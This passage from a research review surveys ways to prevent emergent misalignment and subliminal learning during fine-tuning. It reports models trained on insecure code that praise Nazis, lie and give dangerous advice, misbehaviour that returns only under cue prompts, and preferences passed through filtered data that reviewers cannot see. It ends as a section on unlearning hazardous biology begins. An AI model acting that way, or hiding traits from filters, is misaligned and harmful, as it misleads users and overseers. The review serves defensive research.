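| Invented links in answers to 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 (filtering) |
| Praise for nonsensical physics questions | 1.32 | 2.18 | 1.80 (reward shaping) |
| Typical features of the fan fiction | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83 (filtering) |
| Naming the benchmark that a prompt describes | 8% | 25% | 23% (reward shaping) |

Only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant, and most of the increase in them remained after the researchers deleted 9,732 pairs whose chosen answers contained links. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such habits are tied to broader ones. If other pairs reward fan fiction or generous lists of resources, deleting the most obvious examples leaves much of the cause in place. The supervised data, which the filters did not cover, also contained far more of the unwanted fan fiction than the preference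 data did.

### Tracing and varying a stock phrase

A habit with a single source is easier to remove. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, noticed that Tülu 3 often ended its solutions to mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". They traced such habits with a procedure that does not need access to the model's activations:

1. A language model describes each training question and each training answer in ten short phrases, such as "uses formal vocabulary".
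2. For an unwanted answer, the procedure picks out the description that best captures the fault and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions among the training answers.
3. It counts which kinds of question most often accompany those answers, and checks which of them match the question that produced the fault.

The phrase appeared in answers to problems with two numbered or labelled parts. The pattern covered more than 100,000 supervised examples, and 93% of answers to questions in this format contained the phrase.

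To test whether these examples caused the habit, Murray and colleagues trained models on different numbers of them, some in their original form and some with the phrase deleted. A model that never saw the phrase in these examples never used it, which rules out pretraining as the source. The habit became more common as they added examples with the phrase and rarer as they added examples without it. The developer could therefore weaken the habit without finding and deleting every example that taught it.

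The same approach worked on a more harmful habit. About 250 of Tülu 3's supervised examples correct false claims about inventions, such as the claim that James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to reject true claims in the same format, such as the claim that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the corrections reduced these errors, as did adding questions about real inventions with correct answers. In every version, the model still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

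Later training does not reliably remove such habits. Murray and colleagues followed several of them through DPO and reinforcement learning in Tülu 3 and found that they generally persisted, though they sometimes grew stronger or weaker. The 70-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions also had these habits. A developer who searches only the preference data may therefore miss the examples that started the habit, as probably happened with the fan fiction.

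## Models trained on insecure code: keeping the skill without the wider misbehaviour

Training a model on a narrow dataset can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment* that it also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

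The remedies below try to let a model learn the task in its training data without also learning to misbehave more widely. In most of the experiments the task is itself bad, such as writing insecure code or giving wrong legal advice. The task stands in for whatever skill a developer wants to add, and it makes a hard test because the skill so closely resembles the wider misbehaviour.

Most studies ask the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. A second language model, the judge, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. The share of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that Betley and colleagues found 20% misaligned answers on these eight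 questions, which they had selected, but 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold also shifts the rate substantially, even for the same answers. It is therefore much safer to compare rates within a study than between studies.

### A persona shared by every example

Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, explain emergent misalignment as a spurious correlation. Every training example combines a task, writing vulnerable code, with a persona, someone who hides the flaws. The two always occur together, like the birds whose backgrounds always matched them, so the data do not indicate which one the model should learn. They write the probability of an answer y to a prompt x as a sum over personas p:

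P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) × P(p | x)

Suppose a malicious persona gives a harmful answer half the time and the usual assistant never does. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona from 0 to 0.4 on every prompt, 20% of answers on any subject will be harmful.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. They kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The wider misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone cannot have caused it.

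The persona also seems to exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B, an ordinary chat model, read the same answers after a description of the speaker as either reckless or cautious, and derived a few directions from the differences in its activations. Adding these directions to the model, without any fine-tuning, raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, and the answers stayed coherent. A random vector of the same size had no such effect.

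Whether training activates the persona depends on how much of the model can change. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, compared fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, which saves compute by training small additions to frozen weights. On insecure code, LoRA produced 3.4% misaligned answers and full fine-tuning 0.3%. They suggest that a model can learn the code skill separately when all its weights can change, but that under LoRA it fits the data more easily by adopting the persona. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers, so it is not a general remedy.

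### Defences during training compared

In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) compared defences a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples each.

For the objective, they added a penalty for drifting from the original model:

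loss = ordinary loss + λ × D(new model, original model)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two models' next-token probabilities differ. In the same study, penalising changes in the activations had almost no effect on misalignment.

For the data, they mixed in benign examples equal to 5% of the dataset, either at random or by choosing those with the highest score

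s = (L_mis − L₀) / (L₀ + ε)

L₀ is the original model's average loss per token on the example's answer, L_mis is the average loss of several deliberately misaligned models, and ε is a small constant. If L₀ is 1.0 and L_mis is 1.5, the score is about 0.5. A high score marks an answer that the original model would readily give but a misaligned one would not. The misaligned models had trained on other datasets, so the method does not require knowing the customer's data in advance. Refusals often scored highest but made the trained models less coherent, so Kaczér and colleagues filtered them out.

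To change the activations, Kaczér and colleagues used a persona vector, a technique Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The developer has the model answer questions under an "evil" system prompt and a helpful one. The vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. As in the steering experiments on Dolci, the developer adds a multiple of this vector to the activations during training only. Kaczér and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which the developer prompts the model to behave badly during training only.

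The table shows two of the four datasets and two harmless tasks. "Wider" is the share of misaligned answers to general questions. "Narrow" is the share on questions from the training subject, where a higher figure means the model kept what it learned. The altered algebra task swaps the meanings of arithmetic operators. The last column is for a smaller model that learned school mathematics by reinforcement learning, starting from 66.3% accuracy.

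| Defence | Code, wider | Code, narrow | Legal, wider | Legal, narrow | Altered algebra, accuracy | Mathematics, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 51.6% | 25.3% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 0.4% | 25.7% | 2.2% | 8.7% | 0.0% | 87.7% |
| Evil persona vector | 0.1% | 51.3% | 1.0% | 3.9% | 39.2% | 38.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 1.9% | 53.2% | 16.5% | 18.1% | 38.4% | 91.0% |
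| Random benign examples | 0.6% | 51.7% | 2.3% | 21.2% | 38.2% | 91.3% |
| Chosen benign examples | 0.3% | 52.8% | 0.8% | 21.7% | 38.5% | – |

On average over the four datasets, wider misalignment fell by 96.6% with persona vectors, 94.3% with chosen benign examples, and about 92% with the KL penalty, 87% with random benign examples and 42% with inoculation.

The persona vector reduced wider misalignment the most and preserved the code skill, but it removed most of the harmful legal advice that the model was supposed to learn. In Qwen2.5-32B, it cut harmful answers to medical questions from 64.3% to 3.2%. Chosen benign examples preserved the narrow behaviour on all four datasets in the smaller model. Their average reduction in wider misalignment fell to about 87% in the larger model, while inoculation's rose to about 80%.

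The KL penalty stopped the model from learning the altered algebra at all, because that task requires answers the original model would almost never give. The penalty may do less harm in practice. On a question-answering task in Faroese, a language that is rare in training data, the penalised model scored slightly higher than the ordinary one.

Reinforcement learning with the persona vector left the model less accurate than before training. With weaker steering, accuracy was 66.0%, no better than at the start. Reinforcement learning depends on answers the model writes itself, rather than the correct answers supplied in supervised fine-tuning, and a model steered towards evil probably writes too few good ones to learn from. Kaczér and colleagues averaged the mathematics results over three runs, but the other figures in the table come from single runs.

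### Ablating concepts during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, or CAFT, removes unwanted concepts from the activations while the model trains. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, designed it for cases where the developer has no examples of how the model should behave outside the training subject. It works as follows:

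1. Fine-tune the model normally and record how its activations differ from the original model's. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most. Sparse-autoencoder features are an alternative.
2. Have a person read the texts that score highest and lowest on each direction, and mark the unwanted concepts. For insecure code, these included illegal activities, violence and secrecy.
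3. Fine-tune the original model on the same data while projecting the marked directions out of its activations. The projection also changes the gradients, so training cannot build on those directions.
4. Use the finished model without the projection.

In the biographies case, SHIFT relied on the same kind of human judgement but switched off features in an already trained classifier.

With principal components, CAFT reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral Small 24B. Sparse-autoencoder features worked less well. The models could still write insecure code, and they were much less misaligned than models trained on fewer examples that wrote equally vulnerable code. Having a person select the directions mattered, since using random directions or simply the largest ones gave smaller reductions.

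kh4dien and colleagues also tested two kinds of multiple-choice task in which a spurious cue pointed to the right answer in 100% of the training data and to the wrong answer in the test. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the pronoun that fitted grammatically, while ignoring gender stereotypes about professions. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and sentiment, and the model had to ignore one of them. Ordinary fine-tuning led models to follow the cue on the pronoun task and on most of the topic pairs. CAFT improved accuracy, in some cases from near 0% to near 100%, and here sparse autoencoders did better than principal components.

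CAFT failed on a pair that combined subject–verb agreement with pronouns, because the researchers could not find features that separated the two grammatical topics. The method relies on a person interpreting the model's features to supply information missing from the data, so it needs features that a person can tell apart.

During training, CAFT removes evil concepts from the model's activations and steering with persona vectors adds them, yet both reduce misalignment. To see why, suppose the activation along the evil direction starts at 0, and the training examples are easiest to fit when it is 3.

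| During training, the developer | Contribution the weights learn | Activation after training |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 3 | 3 |
| Adds 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Subtracts 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Projects the direction out | 0 | 0 |

Projection keeps the activation at 0 whatever the weights contribute, so changing the weights has no benefit. Subtraction leads training to adjust the weights to compensate. Drake and Eberstadt observed this when they subtracted the persona direction while training a 7-billion-parameter model on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7% on average over three runs, whereas subtracting random directions left the rate between 15.5% and 19.4%.

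Projection can remove the intended behaviour along with the misalignment. When Nadaf projected the persona directions out during training on bad advice, misaligned answers to general questions fell from 27.7% to 0.0%, but the model also no longer gave the bad advice. When Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction during training on insecure code, the model kept most of its tendency to write insecure code, while misaligned answers fell from 4.75% to 1.6%. Projecting out a random direction only reduced them to 4.4%. This was a single run, but persona vectors showed the same contrast between code and advice, plausibly because giving reckless advice is part of the persona itself, while writing flawed code is easier to separate from it.

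The loss is not inevitable, however. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised only a few sparse-autoencoder features. They chose features that produced misalignment when they strengthened them in the original model and repaired it when they weakened them in a misaligned one. For features that rise with misalignment, the penalty is

λ × Σ max(0, z_k − z_k⁰)²

where z_k is the activation of feature k and z_k⁰ its activation in the original model. Across six datasets, mostly of bad advice, this reduced wider misalignment by 93% and the narrow behaviour by only 4%. But misalignment returned when training continued for longer, apparently through other features or layers.

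### Removing the dominant direction of the weight update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the persona in the weights and need no one to label it. If every example shares a persona, its contribution to the gradient points the same way each time and accumulates. The task contributes in many directions, because fixing a database query and hiding a password require different code. The largest component of the total weight change should therefore be the persona. Their method, GRASP, has three steps:

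1. Fine-tune with LoRA and record the change ΔW in each weight matrix.
2. Find the unit vectors u and v that define the largest component of each ΔW (its first singular vectors).
3. Discard this model, start again from the original, and remove that component from every gradient g:

g′ = g − (uᵀgv) × uvᵀ

If u and v are both (1, 0) and the gradient has rows (3, 1) and (0, 2), the projected gradient has rows (0, 1) and (0, 2). GRASP uses a finished model to find the direction, then applies the remedy during a second training run. It leaves the original model's use of the direction intact and blocks only new reliance on it. CAFT, by contrast, makes the direction unavailable throughout training.

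| Training on insecure code | Misaligned answers | Vulnerable code on test requests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT, sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The original model wrote vulnerable code in 39.9% of cases, so GRASP kept nearly all of the skill learned in training. The CAFT figures seem to come from the earlier work rather than a new run, so small differences are unreliable. In a smaller model trained on bad medical advice, GRASP lowered misaligned answers from 2.7% to 0.5% without weakening the narrow behaviour.

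GRASP also worked, though less completely, on a bias in text written by people. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a model on financial posts from Reddit, 70% of them right-leaning. Without GRASP, the chance of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics rose from 0.336 to 0.473. With GRASP, it rose only to 0.397.

Other evidence suggests that the source of the direction matters. Nadaf derived persona directions from activations and projected them out of the weight gradients, but the rate of misaligned answers barely changed (26.6% compared with 26.7%). Subtracting the persona component from finished weight updates did not help either, since that component made up only 0.3% of the update. GRASP may succeed because it takes its direction from the weight update. Yet when Nadaf blocked directions shared by the updates of several misaligned models, the rate fell only from 22.6% to 20.9%.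 GRASP's directions are specific to one dataset and one weight matrix, which might explain the difference, but nobody has compared the two methods on the same model.

Attempts to repair a finished model without retraining it have done poorly. Nadaf removed the persona directions from a misaligned model's activations as it answered, which eliminated only 36% of the misalignment. Nadaf also edited the weights to remove the directions, then measured how strongly they had to be added back to make misaligned answers more likely. The required strength was no higher than for the unedited model.

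Further training looks more promising. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of benign data, even data unrelated to alignment, can reverse the misalignment.

### Misbehaviour that appears only with a cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether inoculation prompting, mixing in benign data, or training on benign data afterwards removes the misalignment. They asked the models the standard questions, then changed the prompts to resemble the training data.

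In their mixing experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave fewer than 0.4% misaligned answers at every mixture up to 90% insecure code. They then added a system prompt telling the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. With 20% insecure code in the training data, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90%, the figures were 25.0% and 43.3%. Even 5% insecure code left some misalignment under this prompt. They call this conditional misalignment, in which the cue brings back the full range of misbehaviour on subjects unrelated to code.

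The sum over personas suggests why mixing has this effect. In the mixed data, the malicious persona always appears with code and never with conversation. A model can fit this data by making the persona likely when the prompt looks like programming and unlikely otherwise. The benign conversations therefore break the link between the persona and prompts in general, but not its link to code. Breaking that link would require training on good answers to prompts like those in the insecure examples.

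In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues made the benign and harmful data as alike as possible. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and did as well as the original on a test of truthfulness. But it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time when the question about making a quick buck mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% of the time when a remark about boredom mentioned a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

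Training on benign data after the insecure code worked much better than mixing the two. After 10,000 helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the coding template, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, and most of these came from two of the eight questions. The result may not carry over to other settings. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training eliminated misalignment in conversation, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

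Training on legitimate requests for insecure code had seemed to prevent emergent misalignment, but some remained. When the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on these requests gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models.

Inoculation prompting left the most unpredictable cues for misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models mostly behaved well without a system prompt, but harmless prompts, including one that asked for a "truth-seeking" AI, brought back misaligned answers. In another experiment, 90 of about 3,000 training examples gave answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. A model fine-tuned without inoculation answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name in that format. Inoculation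 usually reduced this to almost nothing, but repeating the inoculation prompt when asking the question raised it to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many answers.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts act as cues. Their inoculated versions of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. For each of many other prompts, they compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the inoculated training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misaligned answers was 0.89, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text. For a harmless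 habit, writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for meaning. A developer could therefore use activations to search for risky prompts that are worded differently from the inoculation prompt, though the result does not show that the similar activations cause the misbehaviour.

Several facts make these findings less alarming. The remedies usually reduced misalignment even when the cue was present. In the original work, prompts that evoked coding had already raised GPT-4o's misalignment rate from 20% to 65% before any remedy was applied. Inoculation also left less misalignment when the model trained on answers it had written itself. Under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1's rate was 11.6% after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. Training on its own answers also stopped milder prompts from triggering misalignment.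 Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way. Including written reasoning in the training data helped too, lowering DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the inoculation prompt from 18.4% to 3.1%. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses both self-written answers and written reasoning. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that setting, although they did not include the inoculation prompt in their tests.

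Dubiński and colleagues did not study the KL penalty or persona vectors, and nobody appears to have tested these methods, CAFT or GRASP with prompts that resemble the training data. Kaczér and colleagues' chosen benign examples are a form of mixing, so they may well leave conditional misalignment, but this is also untested. CAFT and GRASP have a better chance of preventing it in principle, because they block the persona on the insecure examples themselves, whereas mixing leaves the persona useful on those examples. The model could still learn a code-specific persona through directions that CAFT and GRASP miss. Repeating the eight standard questions with the Python template would be an easy first check.

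## Preferences passed on through filtered data

A reviewer could have seen what was wrong with the insecure code in the previous case. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning, in which training data changes a model's preferences without containing anything a reviewer would object to.

### The original experiment

Cloud and colleagues gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt saying that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining lists without the system prompt. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that these students named owls as their favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.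 Broad misalignment also passed from teacher to student through numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the experiment with open models, training each student on 10,000 lists. As in the original, a control student learned from lists written without the system prompt. The effect appeared again in Qwen2.5-7B and was stronger for politicians than for animals. Qwen named Trump in 0.06% of its answers after training on the control lists, and in 78% after training on lists from a teacher prompted to favour him. But Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named their teacher's animal less often than the control student did. The effect was weaker in Gemma and almost absent in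 Ministral.

A trained classifier could barely distinguish the panda teacher's lists from the control lists. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the teacher's numbers across its answers, the transfer fell sharply. This suggests that the signal depends on the sequence of the numbers.

How much of the transfer depends on number frequencies varies by model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The random numbers preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Evening out the frequencies might therefore protect some student models but do little for others.

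### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues found that number lists carried preferences mainly between copies of the same base model. Their explanation is that similar weights have similar gradients. Suppose the shared starting weights are θ₀ and the teacher's are θ₀ + δ, where δ is a small change that produces the trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the original model's by about Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

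δᵀ(ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input is about.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is a + b, and its preference for owls is b. A teacher with a = 0 and b = 1 outputs 1 on number prompts. A student trained to match this output raises both weights equally and stops at a = b = 0.5, so its preference for owls rises to 0.5 without any training on animals. In a different base model, the weights that affect numbers might not affect the preference for owls, which would then stay the same.

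A shared starting point helps but is not necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on number lists and counted those that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student did.

| Teacher and student (Pythia) | Share of students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
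| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

The strongest transfers between different models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability. Larger models show a similar contrast. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained two students on a million lists from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student did so in a few per cent.

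The gradient argument assumes that the trait is in the teacher's weights, but the owl teacher's preference came only from a system prompt. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the prompt acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that fine-tuning on the teacher's lists gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists, the student picked up almost none of the preference.

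Blank and colleagues also found that preferences did not transfer for animals whose vectors failed to change the original model's preference, including rabbits and frogs. Feng and colleagues later transferred preferences for both animals to the same Qwen model by changing the training settings, so the vector predicts transfer less reliably than it first appeared to.

### Paraphrases that contradict the preference

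Number lists are unusual training data. Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, using GPT-4.1 nano as both teacher and student. Teachers prompted to love an animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning. A second language model scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that scored above 0.95 and contained no words related to the animal. Control students trained on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

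The preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points relative to the control, and the preference for eagles rose by 11.1. The preferences for elephants and wolves each rose by between 2 and 3 points, and the rise for owls was not statistically significant.

The researchers then had the dolphin and eagle teachers paraphrase insults to their favourite animals, such as a sentence calling dolphins vicious bullies. Students still came to prefer dolphins by 18.1 points more than the control students did, and eagles by 12.8. The control students were trained on equally hostile sentences about dolphins and showed no significant change, so frequent mention of dolphins doesn't explain the effect.

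A third model checked the paraphrases for softened insults, and manual inspection confirmed only seven cases for dolphins, or 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. But no person checked the full set, so slight differences in meaning may remain. Training a student from a different base model would have been a useful test, because meaning should transfer to it much better than a signal specific to one model's weights.

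### Filtering by influence instead of meaning

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour, regardless of what the example says. It is a data intervention when developers use the estimates to decide what to delete. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three such methods on three models with three animals each. The most accurate, EK-FAC, approximates the influence of a training item z as

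g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(q)

where g(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, g(q) is the gradient on an answer q that names the animal, and H describes the curvature of the loss. The score is high when learning z also makes the answer q more likely.

The method worked well for Qwen2.5-3B and dogs, where training on only the highest-scoring 10% of tokens produced the same preference as training on all of them. For elephants, the scores separated harmful from harmless data much less clearly. Across the nine combinations of model and animal, deleting tokens worked better than deleting whole lists. For whole lists, EK-FAC gave no statistically reliable signal in three of the nine combinations. The two methods that need less computation, which compare only gradient directions, did worse.

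Divergence tokens usually worked better than attribution. These are the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers, and *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* had traced most of the effect to them. A developer needs several comparison teachers with other preferences to find these tokens, and an example of the unwanted answer to use attribution, so neither method helps much against a trait that nobody has thought to look for.

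### Blocking the transfer in training, weights or activations

Liminal training changes the objective and does not require knowing the trait. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, add the same kind of KL penalty that Kaczér and colleagues used against emergent misalignment, but its weight stays at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero. Across five models trained on number lists, the average rise in the probability of naming the animal fell from 3.0 points to 0.2. With worked solutions to mathematics problems, it fell from 3.3 points to 0.9, while the gain in mathematics accuracy fell only from 23.0 to 22.2 points. However, Llama lost over 7 points of its mathematics gain, and Gemma kept nearly a third of its rise in preference. Applying the penalty only in the last pass worked less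 well, which suggests that students pick up the trait early.

STIFLE edits the weight update. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, had one teacher write data for ten tasks, including number lists, code and news summaries, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the student on each. The trait should appear in every update to about the same degree, while the skills vary from task to task. With Δ̄ as the average update and S as the covariance of the updates, they estimate the trait's direction as

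u = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

Suppose three updates have trait components of 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 and skill components of 2, 5 and 8. The average update is (1, 5), which points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.02 and 6 and the covariance is zero, so S⁻¹Δ̄ = (1/0.02, 5/6) = (50, 0.83), which points almost entirely towards the trait.

For each task, Egan and colleagues estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the update. In every task tested, some strength of subtraction removed the preference without harming performance. Much larger edits made the model mention the animal when asked about unrelated subjects, so a developer could use them to discover an unknown trait. But the method needs varied datasets from one teacher, and the experiments used one Qwen model and the same system prompt for every task. A trait that appears only on certain prompts might vary too much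 between tasks for STIFLE to find.

At one layer of the trained student, Blank and colleagues reset the component of its activations along the learned vector to its value in the original model. This removed over half of the preference, but less than they removed by cleaning the teacher's activations before it generated any data.

### The low-rank objection

Most of these experiments used LoRA, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix can change. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer was strongest at middle ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent in full fine-tuning, where all the weights can change. If this result holds, developers could avoid the problem by using full fine-tuning.

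Feng and colleagues traced part of this pattern to the learning rate, which Nief and colleagues had kept the same for every rank. When Feng and colleagues tuned it for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 lists, the rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for the fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect. Tang and colleagues also observed transfer under full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model. Subliminal learning therefore does not require LoRA, although LoRA greatly reduces the amount of data needed.

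The choice of learning rate also favours the effect, because Feng and colleagues used the rate that produced the strongest preference. When they instead used the rate that best predicted unseen lists, as a developer might, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred at low ranks, but preferences for owls and dogs barely transferred at any rank.

Nief and colleagues' other objection, that the preference depends on the system prompt, still holds. At rank 32, a Qwen student trained on lists from a teacher that preferred wolves named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% with no system prompt. Feng and colleagues used the same system prompt in training and testing, so their results do not address this. The dependence on the prompt resembles conditional misalignment, and it offers limited protection if users also get the model's default prompt.

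Penalties on the size of the weight changes strengthened transfer. In a rank-128 student trained on 10,000 lists, adding a penalty raised the rate of naming cats from zero to about 80%. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, and that such penalties favour simple changes over memorising the lists. Liminal training instead penalises changes in the model's outputs, which may be why it had the opposite effect. But the type of penalty cannot fully explain the difference, since a stronger KL penalty in DPO also increased transfer in one of Feng and colleagues' experiments. No study has compared liminal training with weight penalties on the same students.

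### What a filter can recognise

Some hidden transfers come from meaning that a filter missed. In the phantom transfer experiment, a teacher model that preferred Catholicism answered ordinary questions, and a language model removed answers that hinted at this preference. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining answers. When they generated new answers and filtered them with a different model, low-rank students named Catholicism about half as often. A better filter therefore helps when the data still contain hints.

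Choosing which data to keep can itself pass on a preference. In another experiment, Feng and colleagues started with existing pairs of answers that the teacher had not written. They kept the pairs where a prompt about loving owls most increased the teacher's preference for the chosen answer, and students trained on those pairs came to favour owls. If developers used a model with an unwanted preference to filter data, the filtering might accidentally pass that preference on.

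Skills can pass through filtered data as well. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher to count letters, collected its answers to ordinary instructions and removed anything related to spelling or counting letters. A student trained on the remaining 11,000 examples became better at counting letters.

A filter can remove only what it can detect. Token filtering worked on Dolci's bold type because the habit consisted of the bold marks themselves, and a filter for factual knowledge can look for text that states the facts. A preference can instead be passed on through the teacher's choice of numbers or synonyms, which a search for mentions of animals will not find. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Using a teacher from another model family would also weaken the signal in number lists, but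 it would not stop a preference that the text still hints at.

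## Hazardous biology knowledge: filtering before training or unlearning after it

Before training a language model, developers who don't want it to help someone build a biological weapon can find and delete the documents that teach the relevant biology, which is a data intervention. If the model already exists, they can try to make it unlearn the material by changing its weights, which is an internal edit.

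### The retraining standard

Research on unlearning first grew because of privacy law, as Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) recount in *The WMDP Benchmark*. If people can demand that a company delete their records, the natural goal is the model that training without those records would have produced.

This target also determines what the model should score on tests. A model that never learned the material should get about 25% of four-option questions right. Getting every question wrong requires information about the correct answers, so pushing the score as low as possible is not unlearning.

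Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction between unlearning and untraining implies that, for hazardous knowledge, the comparison model must have trained without any text that teaches the topic. Making such a model means repeating pretraining. Each of the 6.9-billion-parameter models described below took about 15,600 hours of processor time, or five days on 128 chips, and leading commercial models take far more. Unlearning is attractive because it avoids repeating pretraining, but researchers who don't retrain have no such model to compare their results with.

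### The WMDP benchmark

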